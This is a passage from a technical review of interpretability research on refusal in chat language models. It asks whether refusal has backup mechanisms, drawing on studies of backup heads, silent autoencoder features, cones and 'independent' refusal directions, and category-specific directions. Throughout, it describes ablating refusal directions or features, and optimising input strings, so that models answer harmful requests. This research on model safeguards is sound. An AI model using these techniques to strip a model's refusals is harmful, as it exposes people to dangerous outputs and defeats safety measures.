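Frank tested for this, though with a different question in mind. In Qwen3 8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2 2B, he looked for an early head that starts refusal, which he calls the gate, and for later heads that strengthen the signal. He then ablated the gate and measured how much the later heads pushed the output towards refusal. Ten of the fourteen later heads pushed less, whereas self-repair predicts that they would push harder. At least part of the refusal mechanism in these models is therefore a chain in which later heads depend on earlier ones rather than fill in for them.

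This doesn't rule out backups elsewhere. Frank chose the later heads because they already contributed to refusal in the intact model, a criterion that would have excluded a dormant backup. Gong and colleagues describe a dormant backup head in GPT-2 Small. It normally adds only 0.07 to the margin between the two names, but it adds 0.21 after the name movers are removed.

Another test, based on the toy model, is to erase $r$ once and see whether refusal returns. Reblitz-Richardson did roughly this in OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction from the output of layer 16 at every token, on 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 78. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17, all in coherent text. Removing any of five random directions at the same place changed none of its decisions.

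This doesn't clearly show later layers writing the direction back. The toy model never ends up with more signal than it began with, and simple repair wouldn't explain why 17 requests went the other way. Rushing and Nanda found that real repair can overshoot, but in one of their cases only the final rescaling could have responded, so no spare component took part.

The weight edit did remove refusal, but comparing it with the single erasure isn't a clean test of erasing once against erasing everywhere, because Reblitz-Richardson describes the weight edit as also applied at one layer, layer 19. The OLMo-3 result shows that a single erasure can fail where another edit to the same kind of direction succeeds, but it doesn't establish whether repair is the reason.

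### Features that stay silent until others are gone

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim to have found backups for refusal. They studied the chat versions of Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned set of tens of thousands.

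For each of 861 harmful requests, they started with the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction and narrowed these to a smaller set whose ablation made the model comply. Across all requests, this gave 110 distinct features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Ablating them produced harmful answers to 70 per cent of the requests in Llama and 33 per cent in Gemma.

Prakash and colleagues then checked whether these features had been active on the requests in question. Most were inactive, including 77 of the 110 in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. Leaving the inactive features out of the ablation reduced the number of harmful answers from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though ablating an inactive feature should do nothing, because there is no activation to remove. They concluded that the inactive features must switch on when the active ones are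 ablated, and that they then maintain refusal.

Even if this finding is accepted as reported, it does not contradict the single-direction result. The researchers chose the features for their alignment with the refusal direction, so a feature that switches on mostly restores signal along that direction, like the fifth head in the toy model. Ablating the direction at every layer would remove most of that restored signal too.

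The silent features may not all be backups for refusal, and this is more doubtful for Llama. After the active features were ablated, 74 per cent of Llama's silent features came on at fixed chat-format tokens, and about 97 per cent of those came on at the token that begins every text. In this type of transformer, as Arditi pointed out in another discussion, later tokens can't affect the activations at earlier ones, so at the first token the model has no information about the request. A feature that comes on there must do so because of the ablation itself.

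Such a feature could still affect refusal, since every later token can draw on the first one. Perhaps the ablation disrupts something at the first token that the model needs for all kinds of text, and the previously silent features partly restore it. That would be self-repair of a general function rather than of refusal in particular. The side effects in Llama fit this explanation, since ablating the features raised its prediction loss on a broad range of text from 2.46 to 3.35, while ablating the single direction left it at 2.46. In Gemma, the loss rose only from 3.40 to 3.55, and the previously silent features became active at a wider range of tokens, with 16 per cent of their activity at the beginning marker.

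A second doubt is that the apparent backup may come from how the autoencoder describes the activation, rather than from the model itself. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30 per cent of their features. A "silent" feature is therefore one that a particular autoencoder didn't use to describe the activation. If two features point in similar directions, the autoencoder may use the first to describe the refusal signal and, when an experimenter removes that feature, use the second to describe what remains. The experimenter would then have removed only part of the signal, and the second feature would represent the rest.

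Ablating an equal number of random active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma, so the selected features clearly matter as a group. But these controls don't show that the silent ones are special. One way to test that would be to ablate the selected active features together with a random selection of other silent features, and see whether this works as well.

Switching on the silent features could push Gemma towards refusing harmless questions, which suggests that they are real backups. When asked about the benefits of meditation, Gemma first described it as potentially harmful and then, at a higher setting, said it was illegal and declined to answer. Llama mostly produced broken sentences containing the word "no". Even so, the evidence for the backup heads in GPT-2 is better, because those heads can be seen doing the right job in advance. The one Gong and colleagues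 describe already attends to the correct name while contributing almost nothing. By contrast, 31 per cent of the automatically generated descriptions of Llama's silent features are about punctuation and programming syntax, and a few are about harm or uncertainty.

Gemma probably contains some features that compensate along the refusal direction, while much of what happened in Llama may be a general response to damage. Another result from Llama looks more like Frank's chain than a set of backups. Using a statistical model of how features interact, Prakash and colleagues found additional features, and ablating only these stopped refusal in 330 of 372 cases. It also cut the activity of most of the original features by 81 per cent. The two sets are not backups for each other, because removing either one stops refusal and one drives the other. In Gemma, ablating only the additional features stopped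 refusal in just 8 cases.

Much of a model's refusal can survive an ablation confined to one layer. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), 75 per cent of Gemma-2 9B's responses to harmful requests were still formal refusals after 250 features were removed at layer 31. Another 15 per cent changed the subject or reframed the request without openly refusing, and the remaining 10 per cent neither refused nor deflected.

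### Different neurons, same effect

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, looked for redundancy in the weights. They compared methods for identifying which neuron rows matter. A neuron row is the set of weights that produces one number in a layer's output, and setting the row to zero switches that number off. Two of the methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, estimate how much each part of a network contributed to an output. The first passes credit backwards through the layers, and the second adds up gradients along a path.

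The researchers used each method to find rows that favoured compliance on harmful requests more than on matched harmless ones, and zeroed them to make the model refuse more. In Llama-3.1 8B, both methods raised refusal of requests involving hate or crime to between 82 and 95 per cent. The original model had refused 49 per cent of the hate requests. Zeroing the same number of random rows from the same layers had much less effect. In one comparison on crime, the model refused 93 per cent of requests when the selected rows were zeroed and an average of 26 per cent when random rows were zeroed.

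The two methods chose almost entirely different rows. In all four models tested, only 3 to 6 per cent of the rows in either method's top 1 per cent were in both. Chance would give about 0.5 per cent. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace", where many different sets of rows are enough to install it.

This redundancy differs from the kind that self-repair provides, because the edit creates refusals by removing rows that opposed them. Suppose that, on some request, five heads in the toy model add 1 unit each and five others subtract half a unit each. The total is 2.5, so the model complies. Ablating any one of the opposing heads raises the total to 3, and the model refuses. Two methods could therefore each cause refusal by removing a different opposing head. This would show that the opposing heads are interchangeable, but not whether refusal would survive the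 loss of the heads that produce it. Eswar and colleagues claim that their sets of rows are sufficient, but not that any of them is necessary.

Real models seem to contain such opposing components. In OLMo-3, one is among the ten components that write most strongly to the refusal direction. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found heads in reasoning models that suppress refusal, and ablating a small share of them more than doubled the refusal score. The paper gives self-repair, an idea it takes from Rushing and Nanda, as one reason why ablating heads has limited effect.

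Installing the refusals also made Llama refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous (57 to 88 per cent on one benchmark, up from 30) and lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. Some of the agreement between the two methods may therefore reflect a general shift towards refusing, which could be easier to produce in many ways than a more targeted change.

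Eswar and colleagues suggest that many sets of rows are sufficient because refusal has several independent directions. They may be right, but their data don't require it. Two different sets of neuron rows could push the activations the same way, just as the five heads in the toy model share no weights but all write along $r$. The audit compared the rows each method chose but didn't measure the directions in which the edits moved the stream.

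## Do several independent directions make refusal redundant?

Eswar and colleagues thought their interchangeable sets of neuron rows existed because refusal has several independent directions. If so, a model might have spare directions as well as spare heads. The main evidence comes from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, which found many refusal directions in each of seven chat models and concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

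But ablating the difference-in-means direction stopped refusal in most of these models, which a working backup would have prevented. The extra directions may be too weak to cause refusal on their own, or they may not be separate mechanisms.

### Searching for directions by their effects

The calculation of the difference-in-means direction takes no account of what happens when someone ablates it. The team behind *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* worked the other way round. They specified what a refusal direction should do and then searched for vectors that do it:

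- As one adds more of the direction to the activations, the probability of refusal should rise steadily.
- Ablating the direction should make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, while its behaviour on harmless requests stays the same.

They turned these requirements into three penalties. The first is large when ablating the vector fails to stop refusal, the second when adding the vector fails to cause it, and the third when ablation changes replies to harmless requests. The search starts from a random vector and uses gradient descent to adjust it until the total penalty is low.

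The team tried this on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ablating the new directions worked about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction. In Llama 3 8B, the rate of harmful answers, as scored by an automated judge, was 2.9 per cent before ablation, 79.7 per cent after ablating the difference-in-means direction and 80.3 per cent after ablating the new one.

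The new direction had smaller side effects, though. In the original experiments, scores dropped most on TruthfulQA. In Llama 3 8B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points, and removing the new direction lowered it by 1.8. Across models, the search reduced this loss by 40 per cent on average. Removing the difference-in-means direction therefore seems to remove some information that has little to do with refusal.

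### Cones of refusal directions

The team then looked for whole regions in which every direction works. They searched for a set of perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every direction in the cone

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

has the two required properties. With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is shaped like the corner of a room. The coefficients can't be negative because subtracting a basis vector would push against refusal.

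To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. But as the number of dimensions rose, the least effective directions in the cone got worse, so larger cones contained more directions whose ablation left much of the refusal in place.

Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the cones of the smaller models deteriorated faster. The residual stream has 5,120 numbers per position in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model, and the researchers suggest that a wider stream has room for more perpendicular directions that affect refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at five dimensions. When the researchers sampled several directions and kept the most effective one for each prompt, success rose with the size of the cone but stopped rising at four dimensions. They infer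 that the model does not support a larger cone.

Inducing refusal was easier than stopping it. In the Qwen models, adding almost any sampled direction caused refusals, even for cones where ablating a direction often failed to stop refusal.

Other behaviours have cones too. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of search to simple factual statements, which the model had to judge with "Yes" or "No". In Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating directions sampled from a five-dimensional cone flipped the answer to true statements at least 97 per cent of the time. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 100 per cent with two dimensions to 27 per cent with five. These cones may control saying "Yes" more than judging truth, since "Yes" was always the right answer in the ablation test, but in either case they control a behaviour other than refusal.

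### How one mechanism can produce a cone

A cone contains infinitely many directions, but it may still reflect a single mechanism. Suppose the later layers decide whether to refuse by reading one direction, $d$, and ignore a perpendicular direction, $n$. Now take

$$b_1 = \frac{d + n}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{d - n}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These two vectors are perpendicular, and adding either one increases the projection onto $d$. If a harmful request produces the activation $x = cd$, ablating $b_1$ gives

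$$x' = cd - \frac{c}{\sqrt{2}}\, b_1 = \frac{c}{2}\, d - \frac{c}{2}\, n.$$

Ablating $b_1$ removes half the signal along $d$. If the model needs more than half of its usual signal to refuse, it stops refusing. Ablating $b_2$ has the same effect, and ablating any direction between the two removes at least half the signal. The model therefore has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions even though it uses only one direction, $d$, to refuse.

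The same construction works with more dimensions, but less well. With $k$ basis vectors spaced evenly around $d$, ablating one removes only $1/k$ of the signal, or a fifth in a five-dimensional cone. The weakest directions should therefore get weaker as the cone grows, and they should lie at its edges. The researchers observed this weakening, and they note that the basis vectors, which lie at the edges, tend to deteriorate first.

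Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a more general version for small interventions. If a vector has no effect on the later layers, adding it to any steering vector doesn't change the output, so one can't tell from behaviour alone which vector the model uses. They also steered two models towards five traits, such as politeness and formality, and found that adding a random perpendicular vector usually made a negligible difference.

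In their other experiment, two vectors for one trait pointed in largely opposite directions but gave nearly the same scores. They take this as a striking case of equivalent vectors, but a simpler explanation is that neither vector had much effect at the strength they used. The mathematical point doesn't depend on this experiment.

Some evidence suggests that the directions in a refusal cone differ in more than their overlap with one underlying direction. In Gemma 2 2B, trying a few directions on each prompt and keeping the best result stopped refusal more often than generating the same number of randomly sampled responses with a single direction. So different directions probably work on different prompts, at least to some extent. With more attempts, random sampling with a single direction did just as well.

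### Perpendicular directions can still affect each other

The basis vectors of a cone are perpendicular, which might seem to make them independent. In one sense it does. If $r \cdot v = 0$, removing $v$ from an activation leaves its projection onto $r$ unchanged:

$$r \cdot \big(x - v(v \cdot x)\big) = r \cdot x.$$

But this only holds for the edited activation. Suppose a head in a later layer reads $v$ and writes along $r$, so that the two directions are successive steps in one chain. Ablating $v$ then removes the head's input, and the projection onto $r$ falls in every layer after the head, even though $v$ and $r$ are perpendicular.

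Something like this happens in real models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* searched for a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore introduced a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$ under consideration,

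$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big).$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ when $\mu$ has been ablated throughout the network. The cosine measures how closely an activation lines up with a direction, so the definition requires that ablating either direction leaves activations as closely aligned with the other as before. The search penalised departures from equality over the first 90 per cent of layers, so the resulting directions are approximately independent.

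In Gemma 2 2B, the team found a refusal direction independent of the difference-in-means direction, in the sense that ablating either one barely affected the other. They then looked for a further direction independent of both, and so on. Each new direction tended to stop refusal less often than the one before, though several did so far more often than random directions. The decline might mean that a model has only a few independent refusal directions or that the search gets harder with each new constraint, and the team leaves both possibilities open.

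Finally, they ablated several of these directions together in Gemma 2 2B. Each added direction made harmful answers more frequent, though with diminishing returns. Ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement. They conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal rather than the same mechanism.

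### Two directions with no spare capacity

Even if that conclusion is correct, refusal may not be redundant. Suppose a model has two refusal directions, and what it writes along one doesn't depend on the other. A harmful request produces projections of $a = 1$ onto the first and $b = 1$ onto the second, while a harmless request produces 0 on both. The model refuses when $a + b \ge 1.5$.

Ablating either direction reduces the total to 1, so the model complies. Adding 1.5 along either direction makes it refuse a harmless request. Both directions therefore have the two required properties, and they are independent. Yet the model has no spare capacity. It is easier to break than a model with one direction, because ablating either of the two is enough.

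If the threshold is 1 or less, either direction can maintain refusal without the other, so the model has a backup. The table compares the two cases.

| Intervention | $a + b$ | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no ablation | 2 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful request, either direction ablated | 1 | Complies | Refuses |
| Harmful request, both ablated | 0 | Complies | Complies |
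| Harmless request, 1 added along either direction | 1 | Complies | Refuses |
| Harmless request, 1.5 added along either direction | 1.5 | Refuses | Refuses |

If a model has a backup direction for refusal, it still refuses harmful requests after an experimenter removes one direction. It also refuses a harmless request when the experimenter adds one direction at the strength it normally has on harmful requests. Adding more than that doesn't show whether the model has a backup, because a large enough addition causes refusal either way.

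When the team compared their single directions with the difference-in-means direction, they added all of them at the length of the difference-in-means vector. That length is the average gap between harmful and harmless requests along the difference-in-means direction, and the gap along any other direction at the same point in the network is smaller. The team therefore shifted activations along the new directions by more than harmful requests normally do, which limits what the steering results can show.

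### Which case do the results resemble?

The paper separately reports two results that are most informative together. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means direction raises the rate of harmful answers from 2.5 to 78.6 per cent. The same ablation barely changes how strongly the independent direction is expressed. So on most of these requests, the model complied even though the independent direction was at roughly its usual strength. A working backup would have kept the model refusing, so this result matches the case with a threshold of 1.5.

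In the reverse test, by contrast, most refusals survived. Ablating the first independent direction led to harmful answers only about 36 per cent of the time in the experiment for which the paper gives a figure. But refusal can survive the loss of a direction because that direction contributes little. If $a = 1.6$, $b = 0.4$ and the threshold is still 1.5, the model refuses without $b$ but not without $a$. The model then has a major direction and a minor one, and neither usefully backs up the other.

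The joint ablations are the paper's best evidence for separate mechanisms, but they are ambiguous about redundancy. Suppose that ablating one direction stops refusal on 40 requests out of 100 and ablating another stops it on 30. If no request is in both groups, ablating both directions should stop refusal on at least 70, even if no request had a backup mechanism for refusal. If ablating both stops it on 90, the model must still have refused at least 20 of those requests when either direction was ablated alone, which would be evidence of backup.

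The paper describes the gains as additive, and its success rates cover all requests together, so they don't show which of these happened. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* also doesn't rule out that the independent directions are slices of one signal. In the example with $d$ and $n$, ablating $b_1$ leaves the projection onto $b_2$ unchanged unless a later layer responds to the weaker signal by writing differently along $b_2$. Ablating both slices removes more of $d$ than ablating one, so success would rise with the number of directions ablated, as it did in Gemma.

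Newer models offer a better candidate for backup. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* used a faster method, based on a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests, to find up to five directions in models from the Qwen 3 family, which write out their reasoning before answering. Qwen 3 8B gave almost no harmful answers before ablation. Ablating the leading direction raised the rate to only 20 per cent, while ablating three directions raised it to 62 per cent and ablating five to 73 per cent. Ablating the second to fifth directions without the first was much less effective than ablating all five.

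Refusal in this model therefore largely survived when either the first direction or the others were removed, but not when all of them were, which is the pattern a backup would produce. The steering results complicate that interpretation, because only the first direction reliably induced refusal. The second did so on some sentences but soon made the output incoherent, and the remaining three had little or no effect.

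A small change to the worked case makes it consistent with both findings. A harmful request now has projections of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4 on three directions, and the model refuses when their sum exceeds 0.7. Removing the first direction leaves a total of 0.8, and removing the other two leaves 1.2, so the model still refuses in both cases. Removing all three makes it comply. Adding 0.4 along either minor direction to a harmless request does not cause refusal. The two minor directions can therefore replace the major one together, but neither can do so alone.

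There are reasons to hold back from calling this established:

- The leading direction may be a poor estimate of a single underlying one, with the others supplying the missing parts. Ablating the difference-in-means direction did even worse, at 7 per cent, and the cone search reached only 23 per cent with one direction. But the researcher ran the cone search with the model's reasoning switched off, so it was not aimed at the behaviour under test.
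- Scoring refusals in models that reason at length is difficult. The paper calls measurement its main problem, and its two automated judges agreed on 84 per cent of cases.
- The pattern varies with size. In Qwen 3 1.7B, one direction was enough to stop most refusals. In the 14B model, even five directions raised the rate of harmful answers to just 19 per cent, which could mean that refusal there has many more directions or that the method missed the important ones.

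The same experiments give little support to the idea that the directions in a cone can substitute for one another. In Qwen 2.5 7B, ablating one direction from the cone search led to harmful answers 67 per cent of the time, and ablating five together raised this only to 72 per cent. If the five were substitutes, ablating one should have had little effect and ablating all five a large one.

### Does the model use the directions that a search finds?

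All of this assumes that the directions are involved in the model's ordinary refusals. A search that selects vectors for their effect on refusal may find some that change whether the model refuses when an experimenter intervenes, but that are not involved in refusal otherwise.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) first demonstrated this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* In the Mary-and-John task, they used optimisation to find a direction inside an MLP layer that appeared to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. As described earlier, the direction combined an idle part with a normally dormant one. They argue that directions in the residual stream, where the refusal searches took place, are less prone to this problem.

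*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which neither part has to be dormant. A language model may have one direction that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The two are unrelated, because English verbs don't depend on gender. But by intervening along a direction halfway between them, an experimenter can make the model follow "the woman" with "are", as if it had a rule linking gender to number. Sutter and colleagues found such spurious features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that the right behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the model.

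*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* already addresses part of this objection. It tests whether any text can move the activations along its first independent direction. An automated search found strings of text that made the direction much less prominent when added to harmful requests. The model then gave harmful answers 36 per cent of the time, about as often as it did with the direction ablated.

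This shows that input text can change the model's activation along the direction. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction, because the search for text also rewarded compliance, so the strings may have worked by changing something else as well. It also doesn't answer the objection in *Parasite Features*, because a spurious direction of the kind described there would vary with the input too, since half of it is a direction that responds to something in the text. A stronger test would be to take unoptimised requests with the same difference-in-means projection and see whether their variation along the direction predicts which ones the model refuses.

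Geometry gives another reason for doubt. Harmful and harmless requests have the same average projection onto any direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector, at the layer and token position where the team computed that vector. The independent directions have to be nearly perpendicular to it, since otherwise ablating it would change their projections directly. So at that layer and position, an independent direction hardly separates harmful from harmless requests on average. It might separate them at other layers, or for particular kinds of harm.

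The direction might also be a standing condition for refusal. In the worked case, suppose $b = 1$ on every request and the threshold stays at 1.5. The total is then 1 for a harmless request, which the model answers, and 2 for a harmful one, which it refuses. Ablating $b$ stops refusal, and adding 0.5 along it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The direction therefore passes both tests without containing any information about the request. It would be necessary for refusal roughly as oxygen is necessary for a fire, and it could never replace the signal that a request is harmful.

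The choice of targets also limited the search. The team produced their example answers by ablating the difference-in-means direction and their example refusals by adding it, and every later search rewarded vectors for reproducing those outputs. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The directions therefore have similar effects partly because of the method, and the search could have missed a backup mechanism that produces a different style of refusal.

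### Smaller directions that feed a dominant one

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found several safety directions without searching for vectors that stop refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse disguised harmful requests, such as those framed as fiction, and compared its activations before and after. They then fitted a linear map to the change and split the map into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for.

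The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it at layer 25 left the trained model unable to refuse. The smaller directions responded to how a request was disguised. One was most sensitive to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing prompts. Removing one of the smaller directions at layer 14 stopped the model from refusing requests that combined an imaginary scenario with an instruction to begin the reply cheerfully, but the model still refused the other families of disguised requests.

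Pan and colleagues used relevance propagation, the credit-passing method that Eswar and colleagues applied to neuron rows, to see how the directions interact. Several smaller directions in the middle layers contributed to the dominant direction in later layers. Most of those they examined strengthened it, but the one for hypothetical framing weakened it. When the researchers suppressed most of the smaller directions but not the dominant one, the dominant direction's projection still changed and the model refused less.

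The directions that Pan and colleagues describe are not independent in the sense used in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, although that paper cites their work as further evidence of multiple independent directions. Removing the smaller directions changes how strongly the dominant one is expressed. The smaller ones look more like specialised detectors that feed into a common bottleneck. A detector for one kind of disguise can't replace a detector for another, and none can produce a refusal if the dominant direction is missing.

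An experimenter could easily mistake this arrangement for redundancy. On a mixed set of requests, removing one detector would leave most refusals in place, because most of the requests never depended on it. The experimenter would see the loss only by separating the requests by type.

The evidence comes mainly from one model, trained on a dataset that Pan and colleagues built from known kinds of disguise, so the specialised directions may partly reflect that dataset. Their method also captures only what the extra training changed. Llama 3.1 8B could refuse plainly harmful requests before the extra training, and any backup it had learned by then would appear among these directions only if that training altered it.

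## Do different kinds of refusal use different directions?

Pan and colleagues' specialised directions respond to different disguises for a harmful request. But chat models also decline requests that aren't harmful, for example because they can't watch a video, because half of the question is missing, or because the request sounds dangerous. If each kind of refusal has its own direction, ablating one direction would leave the other kinds of refusal working. This would be redundancy only if one kind of refusal could take over when another failed.

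### Eleven categories of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests beyond the model's abilities, including "humanizing" requests that treat the model as a person, and two cover requests that are too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last comes from a benchmark for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar.

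For each category, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. They measured the cosine between each pair of directions in Gemma. The cosine is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and typical values were 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were nearly parallel, at 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests had a cosine of only 0.13. Directions computed from different requests in the same category had cosines above 0.95, so the differences between categories aren't sampling noise. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and policy and one for inability and missing information.

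The cosines in the middle of the range are less informative than they look, because ten of the 11 directions start from the average activation for the same pool of harmless requests. If the averages for two categories and for the harmless requests are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions are then sides that meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. A typical cosine of about 0.5 could therefore arise even if the two categories shared only the comparison set. The value of 0.92 is much better evidence of a shared signal.

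Each category covers many topics, so the directions probably track more than topic. To test this, Joad and colleagues rewrote the safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, keeping the topics the same. When they steered Gemma along the direction computed from the rewritten prompts, it cited its own limits more often when refusing harmful requests, up from 6 in 50 to 26 in 50. Two of their six rewrites had no such effect.

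### Adding any direction causes refusal

Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction in turn, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, half of which the model already refused. In Gemma, every direction raised refusal of the harmful requests to at least 92 per cent and of the harmless ones to at least 93 per cent. The other models behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control for whether the model refuses.

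However, when a model refuses nearly everything, there is little room for the directions to differ. At a lower strength, the safety and policy directions still made Gemma refuse at least 96 per cent of harmless requests, but the four directions for inability and missing information did so for only 47 to 71 per cent. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions' results converge at high strength.

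The directions differ more clearly in the reasons the model gives for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the humanizing direction replies that it is an AI and isn't capable of stealing. The model replies that it doesn't understand the question when steered along the direction for incomplete requests. In Gemma, all the refusals induced by the humanizing direction were about the model's limits, and all those induced by the general safety direction were about harm or ethics. The reasons matched the directions less closely in the other two models, where the humanizing direction mostly produced refusals about safety.

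*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports the same combination for two broader kinds of refusal, one for questions that a model can't answer and one for unsafe requests. Adding either direction generally increased refusal, strongly in a Llama model and less so in Qwen and Gemma models. The reason the model gave for refusing depended on which direction was added.

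### Removing a direction often does little

For the ablations, Joad and colleagues pooled refused requests from all the categories and counted how many the model stopped refusing. The table shows the percentages for some of their directions.

| Direction computed from | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
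| Three requests from each category (average of five samples) | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Short questions with clear refusals, from all categories (average of five samples) | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| A curated set from the general safety dataset | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

Most single-category directions reversed few refusals. But a direction that Joad and colleagues describe as a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 87.1 per cent of refusals in Qwen, 69.5 per cent in Llama and 81.1 per cent in Gemma. They take this as evidence of a shared core.

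Their detailed results support a different explanation, that the choice of examples within a category can matter more than the number of categories. The three figures are for the best direction found for each model, and not all of those directions come from mixtures. Qwen's is the curated direction in the last row, which uses only the general safety dataset. Llama's and Gemma's are each the best of five samples that the researchers filtered for short questions and clear refusals. Mixing the categories alone reversed fewer than half of refusals on average. In Gemma, two directions from the same dataset reversed 1.8 and 75.8 per cent of refusals.

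This also helps explain an apparent contradiction. Joad and colleagues report that safety refusals collapse when a safety-derived direction is ablated, yet the general safety direction in the table has little effect. Their claim rests on a separate test with 47 refused requests per category. In Gemma, ablation left no refusals of requests about crime or hate speech, and 11 per cent of refusals from the general safety dataset. The table's pool includes requests unrelated to safety, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the general safety direction reversed only 2.5 per cent of the safety and policy refusals in that pool. The two tests almost certainly used different directions, both derived from safety prompts.

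A single shared direction could explain why adding any of the vectors works and ablating most of them doesn't. Suppose all refusals depend on a direction $d$, and a category's direction $r$ has a cosine of $c$ with it. Adding $\alpha r$ raises the projection onto $d$ by $\alpha c$, which can be as large as the experimenter likes. Ablating $r$ from an activation $x = sd$ leaves a projection of

$$s(1 - c^2).$$

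Ablation removes 81 per cent of the signal if $c = 0.9$ but only 25 per cent if $c = 0.5$, in which case the model may go on refusing. We would therefore expect imprecise estimates of one direction to give weak ablation results, so such results don't show that each category has its own mechanism.

However, a single direction doesn't reverse all kinds of refusal equally well. The best direction for Gemma reversed 97 per cent of safety and policy refusals but only 41 per cent of those due to inability or missing information. The gap was smaller in Qwen, where the figures were 92 and 76 per cent.

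Some of the surviving refusals may not need a refusal mechanism. A text-only model can't transcribe a recording, so it can only decline or make something up. The classifier that scored the responses also tends to count requests for clarification as refusals, while human annotators disagreed about such cases.

### A shared core and a specialised tail

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that the categories share. They ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each category. At layer 20 of Gemma, any two of these lists shared between 767 and 977 features. They describe a core of features that all the categories reuse, plus specialised features for things like stock tips or audio transcription. On this account, each category's direction is a different mixture of largely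 the same features, and the specialised ones give the refusal its style.

The reported core of 893 features common to all 11 lists at layer 20 is impossible if some pairs share only 767. The overlap between pairs may also be inflated. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, which used an autoencoder of the same size at the same layer, reports that only about 91 features are active at a time, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that were never active at the token examined. These would all tie at zero, and if the ranking always put them in the same order, the lists would overlap even for unrelated categories.

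Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much smaller set of shared features and tested its effect on behaviour. They selected 20 features for each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence or drugs. Of each 20, seven were common to all seven kinds in Gemma-2 2B, and ten in Llama-3.1 8B. Suppressing only the common features stopped refusal more often than suppressing the features specific to one kind of harm, even on requests of that kind.

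This is better evidence that different kinds of harm lead to the same refusal mechanism. But Yeo and colleagues began with features aligned with the refusal direction, so they could not have found a mechanism that works without it. They also studied only harmful requests, so their results don't show whether a model uses the same mechanism when it refuses because it is unable to do a task.

### Can one kind of refusal fail while another survives?

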